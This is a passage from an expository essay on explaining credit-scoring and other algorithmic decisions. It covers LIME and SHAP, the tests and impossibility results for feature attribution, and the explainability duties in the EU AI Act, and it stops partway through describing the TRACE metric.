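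*Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) compared 41 methods on the same eight sets of credit data. Several complex methods, including random forests, predicted default better than logistic regression, which was the industry standard.

More recent benchmarks cover many subjects besides credit, and they seem to disagree. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 51 tabular datasets. Combinations of decision trees and modern neural networks did best, while simple linear models came near the bottom. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven widely used machine-learning methods on 20 datasets. An additive model draws a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. The paper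 concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because "interpretable" covers very different models. An additive model can fit a curve to each variable, so unlike a linear model, it can capture that a second missed payment matters more than a tenth. This makes additive models much more accurate than linear ones on some data. But a model with 200 curves is harder to understand than a table with twelve rows. Although an expert could inspect every curve, a refused applicant would probably still need someone to summarise them.

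Rudin is right that developers should have to look for a simple model before they claim to need a complex one. But the benchmarks do not show that a model simple enough for every applicant to understand will always be as accurate. If it is less accurate, a lender that uses it will refuse more people who would have repaid, and those people also have an interest in the choice of model. A useful test for SCHUFA would compare how well the old and new scores predicted default for the same people.

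### Explaining instead of disclosing

Companies also have commercial reasons to explain a model instead of simplifying or publishing it. Rudin points out that a company can charge for a secret model but would struggle to sell three rules that anyone can copy. It therefore has little incentive to look for such rules. A legal duty to explain may not change this, because the company can satisfy the duty with a summary and keep the model secret.

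Much of the support for explanations, including part of Wachter and colleagues' case for counterfactuals, depends on how little they reveal. The lawyers whom State and colleagues surveyed saw little threat to a bank's interests, perhaps because the explanations revealed so little. Even a claimant who wins in Dresden will receive an account of ratings and weights without the formula, and would have trouble noticing if SCHUFA got that account wrong.

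This is a strong argument against relying on explanations alone, but not against requiring them. A regulator or court that can inspect the model can check the summary against it, and the applicant may still find the summary more useful than a formula. The danger is greatest when nobody outside the company can inspect the model. In Loomis's case, the judges had to rely on the developer's description of its own product.

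Companies also defend secrecy by arguing that people would otherwise manipulate their scores. Rudin replies that people can improve a well-designed credit score only by becoming more creditworthy. The complaints about SCHUFA's new score suggest that such a score is hard to design. Some consumers told the advice centres that they felt forced to stay with their providers to protect their points. Staying in an expensive contract may raise someone's score, but it leaves them with less money to pay their bills.

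## Tests of feature attribution methods

SCHUFA could make its new score understandable by publishing the points, because the score is their sum. A company that keeps a more complex model needs a tool to work out what each input contributed, often a feature attribution method. LIME and SHAP, which Blattner and Spiess tested on credit refusals, are among the most popular. Both work on almost any model, since they only need to run it on new inputs and record the results.

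### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, or "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". A model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole but behave simply enough on cases that resemble the one being explained. LIME looks for that simple behaviour in six steps.

1. Divide the case into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph.
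2. Create variations of the case by removing parts at random.
3. Run the model on each variation and record its output.
4. Give each variation a weight, which is larger the more closely it resembles the original.
5. Select a small number of parts and find the weighted sum of them that best reproduces the model's outputs.
6. Present the weights in that sum as the explanation.

The weight in step 4 is exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the variation's distance from the original and *σ* controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Step 5 multiplies each squared difference between the sum and the model's output by the variation's weight, then minimises the total. Whoever runs LIME chooses *σ*, and so decides which cases count as similar. For a credit application, LIME can vary figures such as income instead of removing words.

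LIME is quick for many models. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variations to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. They also noted that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the colour is everywhere. And if the model's behaviour is complicated even close to the original case, no simple sum will fit it well, though LIME can measure the fit and report it along with the weights.

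*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that LIME explanations also involve several sources of uncertainty. One is that LIME creates its variations at random, so a second run on the same case can produce different weights.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP divides the difference between a model's prediction and a baseline among the model's inputs. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Each input's share is the average change in the prediction when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs.

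Suppose a model puts an applicant's risk of default at 50% if the applicant has both recently changed jobs and taken out another large loan, and at 10% otherwise. The predicted risk for an applicant who has done both is 40 percentage points higher than for one who has done neither, and a feature attribution method has to divide that difference between the two features.

| Order | Job change adds | Other loan adds |
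|---|---|---|
| Job change first | 0 | 40 |
| Other loan first | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 20 |

In general, the share of input *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that does not include *i*, |*S*| is its size, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the inputs in *S* are available. The sum covers all such groups. The fraction is the proportion of orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two inputs the fraction is always one half, so the job change gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 40 = 20.

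Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. To justify it, they showed mathematically that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of shares, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties.

- **Local accuracy.** The baseline and the shares add up to the prediction, as in 10 + 20 + 20 = 50.
- **Missingness.** An input that is missing from the case gets a share of zero.
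- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that an input contributes more than before, or the same, whatever the other inputs are, its share does not fall.

This is a strong argument for dividing the 40 points equally. But a model in which each factor always adds 20 points would give this applicant the same shares. Under that model, the risk without the other loan would have been 30%, not 10%. Someone who sees only the two shares cannot tell which model the lender uses.

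The shares also depend on the baseline. The following table gives three choices for the same applicant and the same model.

| Baseline | Risk at the baseline | Job change | Other loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with neither factor | 10% | 20 | 20 |
| Someone who has only changed jobs | 10% | 0 | 40 |
| Average of a population in which half have each factor, independently | 20% | 15 | 15 |

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because every additional input doubles the number of groups. Seven inputs form 128 groups, and twenty form more than a million. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a sample of groups and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, much as LIME does, but uses different weights so that the result approximates the Shapley values. These weights favour groups that contain almost none or almost all of the inputs, because such groups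 show most clearly what a single input adds. If a model just adds up its inputs, no sampling is necessary, and each input's share is the applicant's points for that input minus the average. This is also one of the two comparisons American lenders may use to choose reasons for a refusal.

### Crediting an input the model never reads

The formula does not define what it means for an input to be unavailable. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills in the missing values and averages the results. The two standard ways of doing this can give different attributions.

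*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) considers a model with two inputs, A and B, whose output is the value of A. In the data, B always equals A, and each is 1 for half the people and 0 for the rest, so the average output is 0.5. For a person with A = B = 1, the output is 1, which leaves a difference of 0.5 from the average to divide between the two inputs.

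Suppose only B is available. The *marginal* version keeps B at 1 and draws A from the whole population, as if A and B were unrelated, so the average output stays at 0.5. The *conditional* version draws A only from people whose B is 1. All of them have A = 1, so the average output rises to 1.

| Inputs available | Marginal version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
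| B | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| **Share of A** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Share of B** | **0** | **0.25** |

In the conditional version, B adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages 0.25. B therefore gets half the credit even though the model does not use it.

The marginal version shows which inputs the model used, whereas the conditional version shows how much a person could learn about the output from knowing each input. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional version and used the marginal one as an approximation that is easier to calculate. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right one, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP by calculating the conditional version more precisely were making it worse.

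This choice can be crucial for a duty to explain. If a lender's model reads postcodes but not race, the conditional version may still attribute part of the model's output to race, because race and postcode are related. That would mislead an applicant, but an auditor who suspects that postcodes stand in for race might want this information. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the right version depends on the application.

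The marginal version also has a weakness, because it runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as A = 1 with B = 0, or a 20-year-old with a 30-year credit history. The model was not trained on such cases, so its outputs for them may be erratic. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions are sure to agree only if the inputs are independent of each other. Inputs in credit data are rarely independent. In June 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* still described the choice between the two versions as a source of controversy, and calculated both.

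Neither version can show whether a factor affects what happens in the world. A lender's model may use length of credit history even if giving someone a longer history would not make them more likely to repay. *Null importance* (2026) treats this as a separate question and defines an input as having no causal importance if setting it to any value would leave the distribution of outcomes the same. *cc-Shapley* (2026) likewise argues that measuring an input's importance requires causal context.

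### Testing without an answer key

Researchers rely on substitute tests for attribution methods when they cannot compare the results with the true shares. Anyone can read the true shares off a points table, but *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) notes that they are typically unavailable for a neural network. A developer can inspect every number inside the network, but would need a rule to convert those numbers into shares, and that rule would itself be an attribution method that needs testing. The true share also depends on which question someone is asking, as the A and B example shows.

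**Deletion tests** remove or alter the inputs that a method ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. Blattner and Spiess ran a version of this test by improving the four inputs behind each refusal. These tests catch a method that identifies irrelevant inputs, but they can also appear to contradict a correct attribution. In the example of the job change and the other loan, deleting either factor first lowers the risk by 40 points, and deleting the second then changes nothing. Neither result matches the 20 points that SHAP assigns to each factor.

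In a **retraining test**, the tester deletes the highest-ranked inputs from the data and trains a new model. If the new model is much less accurate, the inputs were presumably important. The tester needs access to the model and its training, which outsiders seldom have. The test can also mislead when inputs overlap. In the A and B example, a new model trained without A would learn to use B and be just as accurate, so A would seem unimportant even though the original model used only A.

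Tests with **planted rules** come closest to checking an explanation against a known correct answer. Researchers construct data in which they know what determines the right answer, train a model on it, and check whether the attribution method finds the rule. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) did this with images that contained several objects, such as a digit and a shape. One model learned to identify the digit and another the shape, so a good method should highlight a different object for each model. A method that finds a simple planted rule may still fail on a lender's network, which combines hundreds of related inputs in ways that nobody designed.

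### Whether the explanation depends on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether an explanation depends on the model at all, which can be done without knowing the true shares. They studied methods that highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a neural network. The simplest of these uses the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel.

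One test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a trained network's learned settings with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the layers nearest the output. This destroys what the network learned, so a method that still highlights the same areas cannot reveal anything about it. Another test trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its explanations with those from a network trained on the true labels. If a method explained a medical scan the same way after the network was trained on shuffled diagnoses, it would reveal nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

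| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient, GradCAM | Passed: the explanations changed substantially |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | Failed: replacing the learned settings left the explanations almost unchanged |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Mixed: the pictures looked similar, but positive and negative contributions changed |

The failures were easy to miss because the pictures looked convincing. Adebayo and colleagues found the pictures strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. An outline of a bird seems a plausible explanation of why a network recognised a bird, even if the method would have drawn the same outline for a network that had learned nothing.

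The original sanity checks did not cover LIME or SHAP, so the failures do not carry over to credit explanations. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* later found that the results depend on the images and the task, and that guided backpropagation passed on the paper's specially constructed tasks. This weakens the case for rejecting guided backpropagation outright, but a method that passes only on some tasks still needs testing on the task at hand.

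Developers of newer methods have adopted the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image classifier designed to produce its own explanations, and found that the explanations changed greatly when random numbers replaced the learned settings. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test supports only the weaker conclusion that the regions depend on what the model has learned, since a method could pass and still highlight the wrong regions.

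### How often the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared methods with each other rather than with the correct explanation. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy had made refusal more likely according to one method and less likely according to another.

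The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, to eight models. They used four datasets: records of 4,937 defendants with COMPAS scores, records of 1,000 German loan applicants, news articles, and photographs. They drew on the interviews to define measures of agreement between two methods, such as whether the top inputs were the same, whether those inputs were in the same order, and whether the methods agreed on which inputs raised or lowered the result.

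For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on the German loans, perhaps because there were 20 inputs to rank instead of seven. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which rated whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings, while two methods that rated individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

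In a further study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and chose which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements in which it appeared. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours the most plausible explanation, which may not be the most faithful. Among 14 practitioners who met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

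Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. LIME describes how the output changes when the applicant's details change slightly, while SHAP compares the applicant with a baseline, so both can be right about the same refusal even when their explanations differ.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods agree more often. This would reduce some confusion for practitioners, but it would not show whether the explanations are faithful, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

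### What the impossibility theorems rule out

People often read an attribution as a prediction of what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for many methods this reading can be no more reliable than guessing.

Their main theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output at the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline to the case. The theorem does not cover LIME or the simple gradient.

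The theorem also makes two assumptions, which Bilodeau and colleagues consider mild.

- The baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. For instance, the user wants to know about small changes in an applicant's income, and the baseline includes people with quite different incomes.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any given behaviour near the applicant with a range of simple behaviours further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

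A user may want to know whether a small rise in income would increase or reduce an applicant's predicted risk. Under these assumptions, there are always two models that respond to such a rise in opposite ways but give income exactly the same share. This is possible because the shares must account for the whole difference from the baseline, so they are affected by how a model behaves far from the applicant. Someone can change that distant behaviour until the shares match, while leaving the model's behaviour near the applicant unchanged.

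Formally, the theorem concerns any test that uses only the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours. Its specificity is the worst rate at which it correctly recognises one behaviour, and its sensitivity is the worst rate for the other. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss recognises each behaviour half the time, so it already reaches this limit.

Two common inferences are therefore not valid in general. A positive share does not imply that raising the input would raise the output, and a share of zero does not imply that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made the second inference, concluding that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on how well the treatment appeared to work.

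Some attributions are still correct despite the theorem. SHAP correctly divides up the difference from the baseline, because that is what it calculates. For linear models, such as a simple points table, attributions show how the model responds to changes. The gradient is also reliable for small enough changes. The theorem concerns the worst case among all models of a certain type, and attributions might be more reliable for the models people actually train.

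Bilodeau and colleagues examined that possibility with five tabular datasets, including credit approvals, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset. For 20 cases per network, they used each attribution method to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. They found the true answers by varying each input by up to 10% of its range and running the model. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradient methods did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

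Blattner and Spiess found SHAP clearly better than LIME at identifying the inputs behind a refusal, which seems to contradict this result, but they asked a different question. They looked for the inputs that distinguished refused applicants from others, a task that suits a method that compares people with a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues asked about small changes near one case, where a method that examines the area around that case is a better fit. A tool good enough for listing the reasons for a refusal may therefore be a poor source of advice on how to get approved.

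They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model enough times to find out. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to determine whether small changes to ten inputs can noticeably alter the output, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how abruptly the output can change. A lender or a regulator with access to the model could run it that many times.

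*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution also fails for much simpler functions, and calls this failure more surprising. One group of related inputs is enough to cause it. The paper suggests giving shares to groups of inputs rather than to individual inputs. In the example of the job change and the other loan, 40 points for the two together would describe the model better than 20 points each.

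### Debugging and stated questions

Developers can find real errors with feature attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell whether messages from online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94% of messages not used in training correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The program had learned a quirk of the data and would probably have failed on messages from other sources.

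The explanation was useful here because the developers could check it. They could count how often the word appeared in each group, then retrain the program without it. If LIME had been wrong, they would have lost a little time. A refused applicant cannot check an attribution this way.

Sarpong and Commey offer a more general defence, in a survey whose search for literature ran mainly to the end of 2024. They argue that every attribution rests on assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually makes no sense until someone has stated them. They identify five choices that can determine the result:

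- what it means for an input to be absent
- what the case is compared with
- the path from the baseline to the case
- which variations count as nearby
- what quantity the method passes back through a network

Not every method involves all five. SHAP depends mainly on the first two, and LIME on which variations count as nearby. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind any published attribution.

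To support explanation duties, a regulator could require every lender to use the marginal version and the same baseline, then recalculate the shares and compare them with the notice. Two lenders with the same model would have to give the same reasons. But the impossibility theorem would still hold for any fixed baseline that meets its conditions. The notice could accurately state what distinguished the applicant from the average without showing that a higher income would help.

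Such checks also matter because developers can build models that yield misleading explanations.

### Whether the decision was wrong

Even a perfectly faithful attribution may not help an applicant who believes the refusal was a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues make this argument formally. They call a decision *normatively* correct if it matches the truth, as when a bank lends to someone who would repay. A decision is *epistemically* correct if it matches the true probability of repayment for people with the applicant's real data, given how much risk the bank accepts. The actual decision depends on the bank's model and the data it holds, either of which may be wrong.

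An explanation that conflicts with common sense can show that some of a model's estimates are wrong without showing which ones. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances, when most people would expect the reverse. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if this expectation is right and LIME's simple sum fits the model well enough, some of the model's estimates near the applicant must be wrong. But LIME describes a trend across many variations of the application, and the error could be in any of them. The estimate for the applicant might be accurate, and even if it is not, it may still fall on the correct side of the bank's threshold.

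They reach a slightly stronger conclusion for counterfactuals and for Anchors, a tool that finds conditions sufficient to produce a decision. If one of these explanations conflicts with a correct intuition, the model makes a wrong decision about somebody similar to the applicant, but not necessarily about the applicant. They are more pessimistic about one variant of Shapley values, which relies heavily on the model's outputs for people very unlike the applicant and so cannot reliably show even that the model makes an error about similar people. Since most models make some errors, a bank could accept any of these findings and reasonably keep its decision. The intuition may also be wrong. Exceptionally high incomes can go with irregular self-employment, so a higher income might legitimately count against someone.

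Disagreement among equally good models is better evidence about whether a decision is wrong. Suppose a bank trains 100 models by the same process and with about equal accuracy, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve. If refusal is the epistemically correct decision, 30 of the models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 70 are. A model picked at random from this set therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about the applicant. This assumes that the applicant's data are accurate and that the bank has no good reason to prefer its own model. An ordinary attribution doesn't show this disagreement because it describes only the model the bank chose.

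Freiesleben and colleagues would also let applicants see their data, try alternative values in the model and submit evidence the model left out. They argue that the GDPR arguably already gives people these rights, and that companies should not treat explanations alone as an adequate effort to comply. The Court of Justice did not go that far in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The proposals would cost money and might expose a company's model. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that it may be questionable whether a company should automate decisions if it cannot support the people who contest them. They leave open who should provide the evidence when the company's interests conflict with the applicant's, as they often do in a dispute.

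They accept that a strange explanation can be a starting point for a complaint, but think overturning a decision takes other evidence. Court records fit this view. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) analysed 168 lawsuits over algorithmic decisions and found that success was strongly associated with access to evidence, not with the quality of the explanation. Challenges without that access failed on procedural grounds before any court considered whether the decision was right. The paper acknowledges that people who obtained evidence may have had stronger cases to begin with, a selection effect it could not fully rule out.

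## The EU AI Act and attempts to define explainability as a testable requirement

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, extends the duty to explain well beyond credit. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses in this category, such as recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as lifts and medical devices. The Act also distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it (for example, a bank that buys a credit-scoring model).

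Three articles deal most directly with explanation.

| Article | Who owes the duty | Who benefits | What they should get | Terms left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret and use appropriately | "sufficiently transparent", "interpret" |
| 14 | Mainly the provider | The people who oversee the system | The ability to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it | "correctly interpret", "effectively" |
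| 86 | Deployer | A person affected by a decision | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | "clear and meaningful", "main elements" |

The Act defines none of the terms in the last column, and they can have quite different meanings. A loan officer might interpret a score of 550 by knowing how often people with that score default, or by knowing which factors lowered it. A provider could supply the first kind of information for any model, however opaque. The second kind needs an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation, and Article 13 does not clearly require either.

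Article 86 is unusual in a law that mostly regulates products. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) describe it as the Act's only real right for affected people. The European Parliament added it late in the negotiations, and neither the European Commission's draft nor the member states' position included anything similar.

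The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers decisions based on systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The right does not extend to Annex I, so patients cannot use it to demand an explanation from a hospital just because a medical device contains AI.

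It is also unclear how much the decision must depend on the system. Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" its output, but recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. Wendehorst and Dorffner favour the broader reading, which includes any use that could substantially influence the result. Otherwise, they argue, the article would add little to the GDPR, which the SCHUFA ruling of 2023 had already extended to scores that lenders rely on heavily.

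The Act exempts listed systems that do not materially influence decisions, which may create a loophole. An employer could claim that it had used its recruitment software only for minor tasks and refuse to explain anything. Wendehorst and Dorffner would accept the exemption if the system qualifies when the provider puts it on the market, but they would not let the deployer of a high-risk system avoid the duty to explain by describing its own use as minor.

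### When the duties begin

The duties in Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only gained time.

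It is less certain when Article 86 takes effect. The amendment postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it formally keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a page that predates the amendment, gives the same date. But the right applies only to decisions based on a high-risk system, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among the postponed provisions. A job applicant rejected in autumn 2026 could argue that Annex III already lists recruitment software, and the employer could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet.

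A transitional rule in the amended Article 111 favours the employer. The Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new starting date only if the systems' designs change significantly after that date. Read literally, this rule covers every Annex III system now in use, so Article 86 would have no practical effect before December 2027. A bank could keep using an older credit model for years without owing anyone an explanation under the Act, and providers could keep selling new copies of that model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

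This seems the better reading, but the amendment does not expressly settle the question. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists the rules that took effect in August and does not mention Article 86.

Article 86 may change little for borrowers, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. They can rely on the GDPR, as CK did against Dun & Bradstreet, or on the new Consumer Credit Directive. Article 86 matters more to job applicants, students and benefit claimants when a person makes the final decision with the help of AI, since the GDPR may not cover such cases.

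### Principles and standards

Technical standards should eventually make Articles 13 and 14 more precise. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act, including ones on transparency and human oversight. Once the EU officially recognises a standard, regulators presume that a company that follows it complies with the requirements it covers. The standards were originally due in April 2025, and in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council gave the delay as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Auditors therefore still have no official European test of whether a system is "sufficiently transparent".

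The finished standards will still leave a gap, because the presumption of compliance covers the requirements for high-risk systems, which include Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 86. A provider may one day be able to show that it followed a transparency standard, while the bank using its system still has to work out what "clear and meaningful" requires.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. They are more specific than the Act about what an explanation should achieve, but NIST set no thresholds for meeting them. The last two columns of the following table suggest how an auditor might apply the principles.

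| NIST principle | What it requires | What an auditor could measure | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs | The share of outputs that come with reasons | An output without any |
| Meaningful | The intended recipients can understand the explanation | How well they answer questions about the decision after reading it | Too many wrong answers, but nobody has set the number |
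| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects how the system reached the output | Whether the stated reasons match a recalculation or a test of the model | A clear mismatch, which is hard to establish for a neural network |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only in conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough | What it does with unfamiliar cases | A confident answer to a case outside its design |

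The first principle is the easiest to test but the least useful on its own, because it does not require the reasons to be correct or intelligible. The third principle is close to faithfulness and just as hard to test.

In their 2022 AI vocabulary, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC define explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. A later technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254, describes methods that suit the aims of different audiences. An auditor could use these documents to check whether a company had considered who needs an explanation and had chosen a method for each group. But to fail a particular explanation, someone would first have to decide which factors are important and who has to understand them.

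### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to connect the Act's wording to properties of explanation methods. One of the three, a legal expert, read the relevant articles first literally and then in light of regulators' views, case law and scholarship. The team also included Article 11, which requires providers to prepare technical documentation. It then translated the result into a set of requirements.

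| Property of an explanation | Article 86 | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only inputs that mattered | Mandatory | Preferable | Mandatory |
| Leaves out no input that mattered | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Covers the model's full reasoning | Not required | Within reason | Mandatory |
| Stays similar for similar cases | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Resists manipulation | Partly required | Mandatory | Mandatory |
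| Is short | Mandatory | Not required | Not required |
| Is detailed | Not required | Not required | Mandatory |

The researchers then scored ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on each property. They used ChatGPT to generate initial scores, then checked these against the literature and changed every one. They did not run the methods on a common set of decisions. Before comparing the scores, they excluded methods that did not suit an article's purpose. For example, they excluded a chart of a model's average behaviour for Article 86 because it cannot explain a single refusal.

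The first three properties make up faithfulness, the next two robustness, and the last two complexity. Within each category, the score is the weighted average

*w* = Σ (*λ* × mark) / Σ *λ*

where *λ* is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for one that is partly required. The published results show that the study divided each mark by 5. A method's overall score is the plain average of the categories that the article requires.

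Anchors, a method that finds a short rule sufficient to produce the decision, is an example of this calculation for Article 86. Its faithfulness marks of 4 and 3 give (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.70. Its robustness score is (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.33, and it gets the full 1.00 for being short. The average is 0.68. The same calculation gives these scores for other methods.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Shortness | Overall |
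|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build rules | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM, which finds the smallest decisive set of features | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE, which generates counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Anchors comes second despite having the lowest possible mark for stability, which the study treats as mandatory. The formula averages the properties, so a method can make up for unstable explanations by keeping them short. A regulator who took "mandatory" literally would set a minimum for each property, and Anchors, CEM and DiCE would fail if that minimum were above 1.

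The ranking also depends on small differences in the marks. If Anchors scored 4 instead of 5 for shortness, it would fall from second place to fifth. SHAP's lead is larger, but it depends on perfect marks for faithfulness. Sovrano and colleagues gave those marks for exact Shapley values and warned that approximations can be less faithful. Even exact calculation does not guarantee faithfulness, because the conditional version of SHAP can credit an input that the model never uses. With a 3 for each of the two faithfulness properties, SHAP would score 0.67 and Anchors would come first.

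The researchers raised and lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2 to test how sensitive the results were, and the rankings within each category did not change. They did not vary the marks in the same way, although the marks are probably more uncertain than the weights.

The study considered mainly methods that appeared in at least ten of 30 surveys, so a better but less popular method may have been left out. It also examined how methods extract information from a model, not how a company presents that information to people. Yet Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision as well as the decision's main elements. None of these methods can show whether a loan officer considered the applicant's file or just accepted the score.

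Sovrano and colleagues write that a high score does not prove legal compliance and should help developers choose promising methods, which is a sensible use. An auditor could not use the score to fail a bank, because the study sets no pass mark and scores the method, while the law concerns the explanation a particular person received.

### Counting poorly explained decisions

Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes a measure that does produce a pass or a fail. TRACE is a set of seven tools for companies that already use AI. The main one, the Explainability Debt Score, is the share of a system's decisions for which no available method gives a good enough explanation. For each explanation, the company calculates

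quality = 0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

Coverage measures how much of the prediction SHAP attributes to the eight most important inputs. Agreement measures how similarly SHAP and LIME rank the inputs, and stability measures whether similar decisions get similar explanations from week to week.

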